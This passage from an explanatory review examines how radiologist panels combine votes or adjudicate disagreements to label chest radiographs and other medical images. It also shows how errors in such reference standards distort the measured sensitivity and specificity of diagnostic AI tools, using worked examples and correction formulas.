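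The number of readers also explains the poor result for Dawid–Skene. Two readers are too few to determine the model's error rates, so the votes alone could not establish whether a lone positive mark was correct or a false alarm. Dawid–Skene's scores are close to those of the rule requiring a positive mark from both consultants, which suggests that it treated most lone marks as false alarms. The same ambiguity affected MACE, but its different assumptions apparently happened to resolve it the other way. If readers who guess mostly answer "negative", a positive mark is a sign that the reader knows the answer.

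Fytas and colleagues also tested a method they call majority vote, which assigned "uncertain" whenever the two consultants disagreed. It reached a kappa of 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the finding. These values are high partly because the researchers used a weighted kappa, in which confusing "uncertain" with "positive" counts only a quarter as much as confusing "negative" with "positive". When they counted every uncertain label as a disagreement, the kappa for atelectasis fell to 0.14.

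A small neural network scored highest, matching the senior radiologist's labels for atelectasis perfectly (kappa 1.00). But unlike the voting rules and the two statistical models, it had been trained on the senior radiologist's labels. The perfect score mainly shows that the senior radiologist's decisions about atelectasis were easy to predict from the consultants' votes.

Fytas and colleagues then applied the any-reader rule to 735 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, for which they had two readers and no adjudicator. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to having a third reader. Using the rule here is risky because the readers disagreed in different ways on the new images. Their kappa for lung opacity, for instance, was only 0.11, compared with 0.42 at Cambridge. With so little agreement, many of the positive labels must rest on a single vote, and we cannot tell from the Cambridge test how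 many of those votes were correct.

### Errors on split and unanimous votes

The pattern of votes can help investigators decide which images to review again. In the original example, a majority vote of three readers produces about 28 wrong labels per 1,000 images. About 25 of these are among the 191 images the readers disagreed on, so reviewing that fifth of the images again could correct most of the errors.

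If there are 20 findings that no reader can see, the majority vote produces about 30 wrong labels, with only about 10 on images that split the panel and nearly all the rest on images that every reader left unmarked. Discussion among the readers can correct errors on split votes, but finding the unanimous errors requires checking images on which all readers agreed, preferably against CT or other evidence from outside the radiograph.

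## Resolving disagreements by adjudication

In a majority vote, each reader's first answer is final. In adjudication, the readers see each other's answers, look at the disputed image again and can change their minds before the image gets a final label. A reader who alone noticed a subtle fracture can then point it out to the others. But a confident reader can also talk two colleagues out of a correct answer, and much of the detail in adjudication procedures is meant to prevent this.

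### Meetings, senior arbiters and anonymous rounds

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025) reviewed 318 diagnostic studies in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*. In 27% of the studies, the experts discussed every case together. In 11%, they judged the cases separately and then discussed any they disagreed on, and in 8% another expert broke the ties. A third of the studies combined independent judgments without any discussion. For the remaining 21%, the reviewers could not tell how the panel reached its decisions. Inconsistent terms make the method harder to identify, because papers also call adjudication "arbitration" or "consensus", as Duggan and colleagues point out.

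In a face-to-face meeting, readers look at the image together and talk until they agree. The Irish breast screening program holds regular meetings of three to five radiologists, sometimes including the one who first read the images, according to Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’*. Talking is quick, and a reader can point to the exact spot on the screen. The readers should still record their answers separately before they meet. *Are two readers more reliable than one?* (2013), a study of neck MRI, advises against going straight to a consensus reading, because nobody can then measure how far the readers differed.

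If a senior reader arbitrates, the readers don't need to meet, but the reference standard then adopts that person's threshold for calling a finding present on disputed images, as happened with atelectasis in the Cambridge comparison.

Anonymous rounds over the web let several readers discuss an image without meeting and without knowing who wrote what.

### How the anonymous rounds work

Duggan and colleagues used the following procedure for chest radiographs:

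1. Three readers label the image independently. If they agree on every finding, including details such as location and severity, the labels are final.
2. Otherwise, a round of discussion begins. The image goes to the three readers one at a time, in random order. Each one sees the earlier labels and comments without names, looks at the image again, enters a new label and can add a comment.
3. If all three now agree, the discussion stops. If they don't, another round begins in a new random order.
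4. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote settles anything still in dispute.

With a limit of two rounds, a panel makes at most nine reads of an image, three at the start and three in each round.

In one case, most of the panel initially thought the heart was a normal size. The dissenting reader measured the cardiothoracic ratio, and the measurement convinced the others. A comment that cites a measurement is useful because the other readers can check it themselves, which they can't do with "looks enlarged to me".

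The random order matters because the last reader in a round sees more opinions than the first, and a fixed order would always put the same person last. The limit on rounds matters because, without it, a reader who kept disagreeing would keep getting the image back and could finish only by giving in.

### Dominant readers and what anonymity can fix

Duggan and colleagues warn that a vocal leader can sway the group, which is a particular concern when panel members differ in experience. They cite *Consensus interpretation in imaging research: is there a better way?*, a 2010 article in *Radiology* by Alexander Bankier and three colleagues.

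If one of the three equally good readers in the previous section dominates so completely that the other two always give way, the final labels are identical to that reader's own. The panel then makes about 75 errors per 1,000 images, compared with 28 for a majority vote.

Deference can also improve the labels if the dominant reader is better than the others. But investigators rarely know which reader is best, and seniority is not a reliable guide.

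In some current studies, one reader could easily dominate the consensus. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), an experienced thoracic radiologist and at least one resident agreed on the labels at each center. A second thoracic radiologist joined only when the first team was uncertain. A resident may well hesitate to contradict a supervisor, and if so, many of these labels are effectively one person's opinion. The labels for whether a disease was present were at least supported by CT. After seeing the CT, the same teams also judged whether each abnormality was visible on the radiograph, which is a more subjective question.

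Anonymity removes rank and tone of voice from the discussion, but readers can still see the vote count, so a reader who disagrees with the other two knows they are outnumbered. A fluent, confident comment can still persuade people, and a stubborn reader can still outlast a cooperative one. In a small group that works together for months, readers may also come to recognize each other's style. If all three readers miss the same finding, nobody raises it for discussion.

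### From retinal photographs to chest radiographs

The web-based method for chest radiographs developed from work on diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that specialists grade from photographs of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade images independently, then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus.

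Krause and colleagues also compared this consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist assign a likely reason to each of the 193 differences. The most common reason, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel). Artifacts that can look like disease, such as dust on the lens, accounted for 20%, and uncertainty about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage accounted for 16%.

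During their discussions, the specialists found that the official grade definitions were ambiguous in some cases. They agreed on more precise definitions, which resolved many of the initial disagreements. Some of the benefit of adjudication therefore came from better definitions, which investigators can write before anyone reads an image.

*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers needed to meet in person. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images, with one panel adjudicating in person and four using a web tool. The web panels' grades agreed with those of the in-person panel with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Two of the web panels also filled in a structured form listing the features they saw, and they needed fewer rounds to agree. The kappas are high partly because this weighted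 version gives partial credit for being one grade off, but there is no evidence here that meeting in person is better.

Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, used adjudicated labels to test models for detecting pneumothorax, fractures, nodules or masses, and airspace opacity (white areas where something has replaced the air in the lung). The test images included 1,818 from an Indian hospital network and 1,962 from the public ChestX-ray14 dataset. Panels of three radiologists labelled the images and resolved their disagreements anonymously online. Steiner and Shetty (2019) report in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* that the final labels often included difficult findings that only one radiologist had detected at first.

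The AUC for pneumothorax against these labels was about the same in both datasets (0.95 and 0.94), but the AUC for nodules was 0.72 in the hospital images and 0.91 in ChestX-ray14. The hospital cases may have been harder. Unreliable nodule labels could also have contributed, since adjudicated panels later turned out to agree least on nodules.

The researchers released their adjudicated labels for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 images. Shravya Shetty, one of the researchers, told RSNA that the dataset's existing labels were "noisy", which made published results hard to interpret. The new labels let other developers test their tools against a common standard. However, the researchers had largely assumed that adjudication was valuable. Duggan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the project, then tested whether adjudication makes labels more consistent than voting does.

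### Two panels reading the same radiographs

High agreement within a panel after adjudication is weak evidence that its labels are reliable, because the procedure continues until the readers agree or run out of rounds. Duggan and colleagues therefore had two separate panels label the same images and measured agreement between the panels.

The researchers used 1,100 frontal chest radiographs from 1,100 patients at five hospitals in India. Based on the original reports, 600 were probably normal and 500 probably abnormal, so abnormal findings were much more common than in ordinary practice. The researchers later dropped 17 images, most of them for poor quality. The readers were nine US board-certified radiologists, split into groups of four and five. For each image, three randomly chosen members of each group formed a panel, so six radiologists read each image.

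The readers marked six findings as present or absent. For nodules and pneumothorax they could also choose "hedge", which counted as present in the analysis. Each panel discussed its disagreements for up to two rounds, and the first group held up to three more rounds on images it had not settled.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individual readers (one from each group) and between the two panels under each method.

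| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any-reader rule | Adjudicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary edema (at least moderate) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority vote was more consistent than a single reader for every finding. Adjudication was clearly more consistent than majority vote only for fractures and edema. The published table has no confidence intervals, so small differences, such as the one for an enlarged heart (0.66 and 0.68), could be due to chance.

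The panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, and most answers that changed did so in the first. This makes adjudication practical, but a different panel may not reach the same answer. In one case, some members of each panel saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. After discussion, one panel labeled it present and the other labeled it absent. An investigator with only one of these panels would have seen only that the disagreement was apparently resolved.

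Even the better results leave a lot of disagreement. If each panel marked 10% of the images as showing edema, an alpha of 0.44 would mean that one panel called about half of the other's positive images negative. At 0.30, the alpha for majority vote, the share would be about 63%. For fractures after adjudication, it would be about 23%.

### Why discussion helped with some findings and not others

Most disputes about fractures arose from oversights, and in the first group adjudication labeled every disputed fracture as present. The any-reader rule gives the same labels, which explains why the two methods' alphas are almost equal. For fractures, discussion required extra reads and had no advantage over accepting any positive vote.

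Readers might also accept a fracture because it is hard to dismiss something a colleague has pointed out. But if the lone positive votes they accepted had mostly been random false alarms, agreement between the two panels would have fallen, because the false alarms would have been on different images. Agreement instead rose from 0.64 to 0.74 or 0.75, so both panels must often have seen something on the same image. It could sometimes have been a harmless shadow that looks like a fracture.

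Readers disagreed about edema mainly because they had different thresholds. Discussion usually ended with the label "absent", and in the second panel 33 of the 116 images initially positive for edema became negative. This brought the two panels closer, but the second still marked considerably more images as positive than the first. The same was true of every other finding except fractures. Discussion can give a panel's members a common threshold, but it can't align them with a panel they never talk to.

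Disagreements about airspace opacity were mostly about what to call it. The first group had 51 disputes between airspace opacity and edema. The readers settled on opacity in 20, edema in 11, both in 15 and neither in 5. Yet the two panels agreed on opacity no better after discussion than before (0.61 and 0.62). If the image doesn't contain enough information to choose between two names, one panel may still settle on a different name from another.

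For nodules, agreement between the panels was already poor, with an alpha of 0.37, and it fell to 0.33. Duggan and colleagues trace the fall to the "hedge" option. The second group tended to hedge on possible nodules instead of calling them absent, and the analysis counted every hedge as present. The fall therefore partly reflects the scoring and doesn't show that discussion made anyone's judgment worse.

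The experiment can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of looking twice. During a round, readers saw the image again later, and they might have noticed an overlooked fracture without reading any comments. A third group that reread the disputed images without seeing anyone else's answers would have shown how much the comments contributed.

### Advice for each finding

Duggan and colleagues recommend different methods for different findings when better evidence about the patient is impractical to get:

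| Finding | Their advice | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Any-reader rule | 0.75, compared with 0.74 after discussion |
| Pneumothorax | Any-reader rule, less firmly | 0.55, compared with 0.51 after discussion |
| Edema, enlarged heart | Define the threshold clearly, then adjudicate | 0.44 and 0.68, compared with 0.30 and 0.66 by majority vote |
| Nodules, type of opacity | Majority vote may be enough, but another kind of imaging may be necessary | Nodules 0.37, compared with 0.33 after discussion |

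The advice on edema has the best support. The advice on fractures is reasonable for a set like this one, where fractures were fairly common. Discussion might be worth the effort where fractures are rare, if it removed false positives. For pneumothorax, the difference is small. The advice on types of opacity goes beyond the table, which covers only whether an opacity was present.

For an enlarged heart, measuring is probably better than voting or discussion. Since a measurement changed the other readers' minds in the example above, investigators could ask every reader to measure the ratio from the start.

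Clear definitions may matter more than the choice of method. *CheXthought* (2026) reports how well readers agreed on 22,712 chest radiographs with at least two independent reads each. Kappa was only 0.23 for "Pleural Other", a label that covers several unrelated changes in the lining of the lung. Readers tended to name the specific change and leave the umbrella label unmarked. The paper concludes that ambiguous labels, not rare findings, were the main source of disagreement in its data. A panel could settle each of these images by discussion, but a better list of labels would have avoided most of the disputes. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026), readers had a calibration session to align their definitions before they read any images.

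### Adjudication tends to add positive labels

In the first group of Duggan and colleagues' experiment, adjudication increased the number of positive labels by between 8% and 66% for every finding except edema, for which the number fell by 6%. Krause and colleagues saw the same tendency in retinal photographs. The specialists' majority vote before discussion identified 88.1% of the eyes that the final consensus classed as having at least moderate retinopathy, and discussion added the rest.

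Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide a recent comparison in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*. Three retina specialists labeled 6,904 photographs for three diseases. They then saw each other's answers and reviewed the images they had disagreed on, and a senior ophthalmologist settled the remaining disagreements. The agreement figure in this table is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. The last column is calculated from the published sensitivities.

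| Disease | Kappa before discussion | Positive after adjudication | Of these, negative by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.66 | 949 | about 147 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.90 | 538 | about 14 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0.97 | 329 | about 6 |

Adjudication made little difference for the two diseases on which the readers already agreed. For macular degeneration, the majority vote had labelled as negative about 15% of the images that adjudication labelled as positive. Almost no labels changed from positive to negative, as the majority vote's specificity rounded to 100.0%. Baek and colleagues don't report how many labels changed because readers reconsidered and how many because the senior ophthalmologist decided. They also excluded 131 images that the senior ophthalmologist could not classify for macular degeneration, so the hardest cases are missing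 from the comparison.

If readers miss disease more often than they report it falsely, most of the positives added by discussion are real. But in these studies the readers who cast the first votes also helped set the final labels, so calling the cases missed in the vote "errors" assumes that the panel labelled them correctly after discussion. Checking that assumption requires evidence from outside the panel.

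### Checks against pathology

Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans, so their experiment measures whether two panels produce the same labels, not whether those labels are correct. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a test of correctness for chest radiographs. It used radiographs from 50 patients with pathology-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with a normal chest CT. Ten thoracic radiologists from seven institutions read all of them independently. Two radiologists at one institution and three at another then held meetings to turn their individual answers into a consensus.

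| Method | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Most experienced radiologist alone | 70.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority vote of three (average of 120 panels) | 65.3% | 98.4% |
| Majority vote of seven (average of 120 panels) | 67.3% | 100% |
| Consensus meeting of two | 62.2% | 100% |
| Consensus meeting of three | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Latent class model of all ten | 72.6% | 100% |

The consensus meetings had the lowest sensitivity. This is weak evidence that discussion does harm, because each kind of meeting took place only once, with radiologists from a single institution. Those three may have been less sensitive than average before they met. A fair comparison would set their consensus against their own majority vote, and the main results don't include it. The gap between 60.4% and 65.3% also amounts to only two or three cancers out of 50. (The published confidence intervals are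 narrow because they describe averages over repeated resampling. For a single panel that finds 30 of 50 cancers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%.)

However, the meetings clearly didn't recover many missed cancers. The consensus of three radiologists missed about 20 of the 50. Eight of the 50 were not visible on the radiograph, so roughly 12 or more of the missed cancers were visible, at least to someone who knew the CT result.

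A study of cervical cancer scans is a larger example of panels agreeing but still being wrong. In *Node-RADS in cervical cancer* (2026), a senior and a junior group of readers each reached a consensus on whether the lymph nodes of 439 patients contained cancer. Kappa between the two groups was 0.78, higher than any alpha in Duggan and colleagues' table. But against pathology, sensitivity was 76.4% for the senior group and 54.6% for the junior group. The published percentages imply that about 110 patients had affected nodes, of whom the senior group missed about 26 and the junior group about 50.

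Discussion could have prevented few of these errors. The senior readers initially disagreed on only 6 patients, but their final labels were wrong for about 35. They had therefore agreed from the start on at least 29 of the mislabelled patients, and never discussed them. The vaccine study in Kilifi had the same problem.

A good test of adjudication for chest radiographs would have several panels vote on the same images and then adjudicate the disputed ones. Investigators could compare the labels from before and after adjudication with a same-day CT, and count how many the discussion corrected and how many it made wrong. The 2026 CT-based validation described above had most of the necessary material, but its readers used the CT from the start, so it has no labels based on the radiograph alone.

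### Disputes that remain after discussion

Readers will still disagree on some images after the final round. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly recommend keeping these images in the study, because removing cases that are hard to diagnose makes a tool look more accurate. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) still excluded every case in which three senior radiologists could not confidently agree, with the stated aim of preventing "uncertainty-related bias".

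That study also sent a case to discussion whenever the AI disagreed with the radiologists. As in the earlier embolism study by Langius-Wiffen and colleagues, mistakes that the tool shared with the radiologists were not reviewed. When the radiologists all agreed, a discussion could therefore change the label only in the tool's favor. Disagreement among the readers should trigger adjudication, and the tool's output should not be used.

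Some researchers avoid discussion altogether. *Ran Score* (2026), which presents a measure for scoring AI-written radiology reports, had six thoracic radiologists label existing reports independently and counted a finding as present if at least four marked it. It avoided adjudication to preserve the normal variation between readers. The individual votes show that variation, but the final yes-or-no label hides it, since a finding with four votes gets the same label as one with six. Adjudication can hide even more, because the readers' individual recorded opinions may also become unanimous after discussion.

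Keeping each reader's first answer avoids this loss. Anyone can then recompute the majority vote and see which labels the discussion changed. It also helps to have a second panel adjudicate a sample of the disputed images without seeing the first panel's conclusions. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical chatbot answers, notes that people often treat adjudication as final and perform it only once. In that study, two adjudicators judged some of the same passages. For chest radiographs, doing this would reveal cases like the pneumothorax on which the two panels reached opposite conclusions.

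## How errors in the standard change the tool's measured accuracy

Some labels will be wrong however the readers combine their opinions, and each wrong label puts an image in the wrong column of the accuracy table. The tool's apparent accuracy (its sensitivity and specificity measured against the imperfect standard) is usually too low if the tool and the panel make unrelated errors, and can be much too high if they make the same ones.

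### When the tool and the panel err independently

Take the 1,000 images from the voting example, 100 of which show the finding, and a tool whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The majority vote of the three readers has a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 99.3%. If the errors are independent, the tool flags 90% of the findings that the panel caught and also 90% of those that it missed. The average counts are:

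| Panel's label | Tool | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Flagged | 70.6 | 0.7 | 71.2 |
| Positive | Not flagged | 7.8 | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| Negative | Flagged | 19.4 | 89.3 | 108.8 |
| Negative | Not flagged | 2.2 | 804.1 | 806.3 |

An investigator sees only the last column. The panel labeled 84.9 images as positive and the tool flagged 71.2 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 83.9%. The panel labeled 915.1 images as negative and the tool did not flag 806.3 of them, so its apparent specificity is 88.1%.

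Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the general formulas. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $s$ and $c$ the panel's sensitivity and specificity, and $S$ and $C$ the tool's true sensitivity and specificity. Then

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi s S + (1-\pi)(1-c)(1-C)}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{(1-\pi) c C + \pi(1-s)(1-S)}{(1-\pi) c + \pi(1-s)}$$

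The first formula is a weighted average. The tool flags 90% of the images the panel correctly labeled positive, but only 10% of those it labeled positive by mistake. Apparent sensitivity therefore depends on the share of positive labels that are correct, which varies widely with the voting rule.

| Rule | Share of positive labels that are correct | Tool's apparent sensitivity | Tool's apparent specificity |
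|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 60.9% | 58.7% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote | 92.3% | 83.9% | 88.1% |
| Any-reader rule | 43.1% | 44.5% | 89.7% |
| Unanimity | 99.7% | 89.7% | 84.6% |

The tool's measured sensitivity is about 84% under majority vote and about 44% under the any-reader rule. Requiring all three readers to agree gives nearly the correct sensitivity, even though it misses two-thirds of the findings, because missed findings are not counted as positives. The remaining findings are representative only if the errors are independent. In practice, findings that all three readers mark are probably easier to detect than average, so the measured sensitivity would be too high.

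### Why false positive labels do so much harm when a finding is rare

Under the any-reader rule, about 14% of the images without the finding get a positive label. There are 900 such images, so the panel produces 128 false labels alongside 97 correct ones. The tool correctly leaves most of the 128 unflagged, and each of these correct answers counts as a miss. With fewer real findings, the false labels make up even more of the positive group. The tool and the readers are the same in every row of this table:

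| Images with the finding, per 1,000 | Majority vote: sensitivity, specificity | Any-reader rule: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.8%, 89.8% | 15.2%, 90.0% |
| 100 | 83.9%, 88.1% | 44.5%, 89.7% |
| 500 | 89.3%, 75.7% | 79.8%, 87.6% |

At a prevalence of 1%, even majority vote makes the tool appear to miss half of the findings. At 50%, the panel's missed findings distort the tool's measured accuracy more than its false positives do. Because the majority vote misses 108 of the 500 findings and the tool flags most of those, the tool's apparent specificity drops to 76%.

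Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same effect for labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. They tested a perfect tool on 10,000 simulated cases at 10% prevalence. When the labels had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, the tool's apparent sensitivity was about 53%. (The abstract lists this figure under a label specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%.) At 90% prevalence, the tool's apparent specificity fell to about 53% when the labels had 90% sensitivity.

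### When the tool and the panel make the same errors

Assuming that the tool's errors are independent of the panel's simplifies the algebra, but the assumption is doubtful for chest radiographs. The tool and the panel use the same image, and they often miss the same faint lesions.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 images show the finding. The panel catches 80, misses 20 faint ones and makes no false positives. The tool flags 90 of the 100 images with the finding and 90 of the 900 without it, so its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The rows of this table differ only in which 10 findings the tool misses.

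| The tool's 10 misses | Flagged, of the 80 the panel caught | Flagged, of the 20 the panel missed | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 72 | 18 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| All among the panel's misses | 80 | 10 | 100% | 89.1% |
| All among the findings the panel caught | 70 | 20 | 87.5% | 88.0% |

A tool that misses one finding in ten appears perfect if the panel missed the same findings. If the tool instead finds everything the panel overlooked, it gets the lowest scores in the table, because its 20 extra detections count as false positives.

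A tool also looks more accurate when it raises false alarms on the same images as the readers. Under the any-reader rule, if all 90 of the tool's false alarms were on images that a reader had also wrongly marked, its apparent sensitivity would be 79% instead of 44%, and its apparent specificity would be almost 100%.

Errors in the reference standard can change a tool's measured accuracy by more than the difference between a good tool and a mediocre one. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results for a tool with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, at a prevalence of 10%. With labels that were 90% sensitive and 95% specific, the tool's apparent sensitivity could range from 63%, if its errors overlapped with the labels' errors as little as possible, to 100%, if they overlapped as much as possible. Independent errors would give 65%. The study's random simulations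 assumed independence, so their consistently low sensitivity estimates don't imply that real studies underestimate sensitivity.

Hiding the tool's output from the panel stops readers from copying the tool, but the readers and the tool can still make the same errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, make this point about dental radiographs, which readers check for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital radiograph revealed only 27% of the disease that tissue examination confirmed. Yet in 33 of the 44 AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, the labels came from people reading the same image as the tool. If a tool scored 90% against such labels and behaved just as those labels do, it would detect about 26% of the disease.

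That scenario is hypothetical, but the review also found two evaluations of one commercial product family. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people reading the same radiographs and 47.9% against specialists reading CT. The first evaluation covered 60 teeth and the second covered 339 from different patients, so the change in reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

### A test with proven lung cancers

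For chest radiographs, the best evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, whose comparison of panels with pathology appeared in the previous section. They mainly wanted to measure how panel labels distort the results of an AI study, so they created five reference standards from the ten experts' readings of the 50 cancer and 50 normal radiographs.

Ten other radiologists then read the 100 radiographs without the tool and, a month later, with the output of Lunit INSIGHT, the tool from the Korean screening study. Huh and colleagues scored both sets of readings, and the tool's output alone, against pathology and CT and against each of the five standards. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

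| Standard | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | 66.4%, 94.2% | 72.8%, 97.7% | 82.6%, 100% |
| Most experienced expert | 77.3%, 88.2% | 80.7%, 88.8% | 87.0%, 86.6% |
| Majority vote of seven | 83.8%, 87.9% | 86.6%, 87.3% | 94.6%, 85.5% |
| Consensus of two | 84.6%, 84.7% | 88.5%, 85.0% | 97.5%, 83.5% |
| Consensus of three | 84.8%, 84.9% | 88.5%, 85.2% | 94.1%, 82.1% |
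| Latent class model | 83.2%, 89.6% | 88.3%, 90.8% | 97.4%, 90.0% |

Every panel-based standard overstated sensitivity and understated specificity, for the radiologists as well as the tool. These standards also understated the tool's benefit to radiologists. Against pathology, using the tool raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points and specificity by 3.5. Against the majority vote of seven, sensitivity rose by only 2.8 points and specificity fell by 0.6.

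The published percentages are enough for a rough reconstruction. The majority vote caught about 34 of the 50 cancers (68%) and had no false positives. The average numbers of radiographs marked as cancer were then roughly:

| | Cancers the panel caught (34) | Cancers the panel missed (16) | Normal radiographs (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 28.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Radiologist with the tool | 29.4 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
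| Tool alone | 32.2 | 9.1 | 0 |

(These counts reproduce the published specificities against the majority vote to within one percentage point.)

The tool flagged about nine cancers that the panel had missed. The panel had labeled those radiographs as normal, so they counted as false positives. The tool flagged no one with a normal CT, so all of its apparent false positives were real cancers.

The reconstruction also shows why the benefit shrank. With the tool, the average radiologist found about three more cancers, but the panel had labeled only one of them, so the other two counted as new false positives. These canceled out the radiologist's real improvement on normal radiographs, which was about two fewer false positives.

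The tool's high apparent sensitivity is a sign that it shared the panel's errors. It flagged about 95% of the cancers that the panel caught but only 57% of those that the panel missed. If its errors had been independent of the panel's, both figures and the apparent sensitivity would have been near 83%. Huh and colleagues suggest that the tool shared the readers' weaknesses because it was trained on cancers that experts could see. Still, it did more than reproduce experts' labels. It found 83% of the cancers, whereas a tool that only reproduced those labels would have found about 69%, by the reasoning that Alkhattab and Bokhary applied to dental tools.

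### Panel size and the latent class model

Huh and colleagues also formed every possible panel of three, five, seven and nine readers from their ten experts. The average sensitivity of the majority vote was 65.3% with three readers, 66.3% with five, 67.3% with seven and 68.0% with nine, while specificity rose from 98.4% to 100%. Tripling the panel therefore caught one or two more cancers out of 50. The experts evidently missed many of the same cancers, because if each had caught about 65% of them and their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have caught 72% with three readers and 83% with nine.

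The latent class model of all ten experts came closest to pathology, identifying 72.6% of the cancers. It was also the only standard under which the tool's benefit to sensitivity (5.1 points) did not differ significantly from the benefit measured against pathology. This is encouraging, but the model used ten experts and the majority vote seven, and their results differed by only about two cancers. Because the ten experts almost never marked a normal radiograph, the model may have counted some cancers that fewer than half of them had marked.

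A more accurate standard did not always give a more accurate result for the tool. The tool's apparent sensitivity was 97.4% against the latent class labels, almost 15 points too high. Against the labels of the single most experienced expert it was 87.0%, much closer to the true value, but only because two errors offset each other. The expert had labeled about three normal radiographs as abnormal, and the tool flagged none of them, so they counted as misses and lowered its apparent sensitivity. Without these false positives, the figure would have been about 94%.

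The study has only 100 radiographs, and its very small p-values, like its narrow confidence intervals, come from repeated resampling and overstate the certainty. All ten radiologists also read with the tool second, so practice may have contributed to the benefit. That would affect the 6.4 points, but it cannot explain why the same readings showed a smaller benefit under a different standard. (Two of the study's authors had research grants from the tool's developer.)

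The composition of the sample matters more. Half of the people had cancer, and the controls had none of the scars or benign nodules that readers mistake for cancer. If 1% of people had cancer and the panel wrongly marked 1% of the rest as positive, 1,000 radiographs would yield about 7 correct positive labels and 10 false ones. The tool's apparent sensitivity would then probably fall below 50%, instead of rising to 95%. So the direction of the bias in this study may not hold in a screening program.

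Errors in the standard can also exaggerate a tool's benefit. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee radiographs for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI classifier. The classifier was trained on labels from the same public dataset as the test images. Measured against that dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the classifier to 65.3% with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two residents then classed 23 of the images as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

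A classifier that reproduces a dataset's labeling errors can lead its users to make the same errors, which are then scored as correct. The study doesn't prove that this happened. Dropping 23 images made any benefit harder to detect, and the new panel agreed poorly (kappa 0.38 for a yes-or-no label), so its labels are not clearly better. The contrast with Huh and colleagues is still plausible, because errors in the standard reduce the measured benefit of a tool that finds what the panel missed and inflate it for a tool that repeats those errors.

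### Correcting for assumed error rates

If investigators know the panel's error rates and can assume independent errors, they can run the formulas backward. Let $N$ be the number of images, $L$ the number of positive labels, $T$ the number of images the tool flagged, and $B$ the number it flagged that the panel labeled as negative. The tool's corrected sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{cT - B}{L - (1-c)N}$$

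In the worked example, $T$ is 180, $B$ is 108.8 and $L$ is 84.9. With the panel's true specificity of 99.275%, the formula gives the correct tool sensitivity of 90%. The panel's sensitivity $s$ affects only the tool's corrected specificity, which is $(s(N-T) - (L-T+B))/(sN-L)$. In the example, this is fairly stable, at 91% if the investigators assume a panel sensitivity of 70% and 89% if they assume 90%.

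The corrected sensitivity is much less stable. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested this type of correction on simulated data. It worked well when errors were independent, but at a prevalence below 10% or above 90% it could produce impossible values, above 100% or below zero. One of Sherwin's own examples gives a corrected specificity of 100%, but the formula's unrounded result is 101.5%.

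The correction failed when the simulated errors of the test and the standard were dependent. Sherwin considers independence reasonable if the two work by different mechanisms, which isn't true of a tool and a panel reading the same radiograph. In Huh and colleagues' data, the majority vote had a specificity of 100%, so the correction would have left the tool's sensitivity at about 95%, although the true value was 83%.

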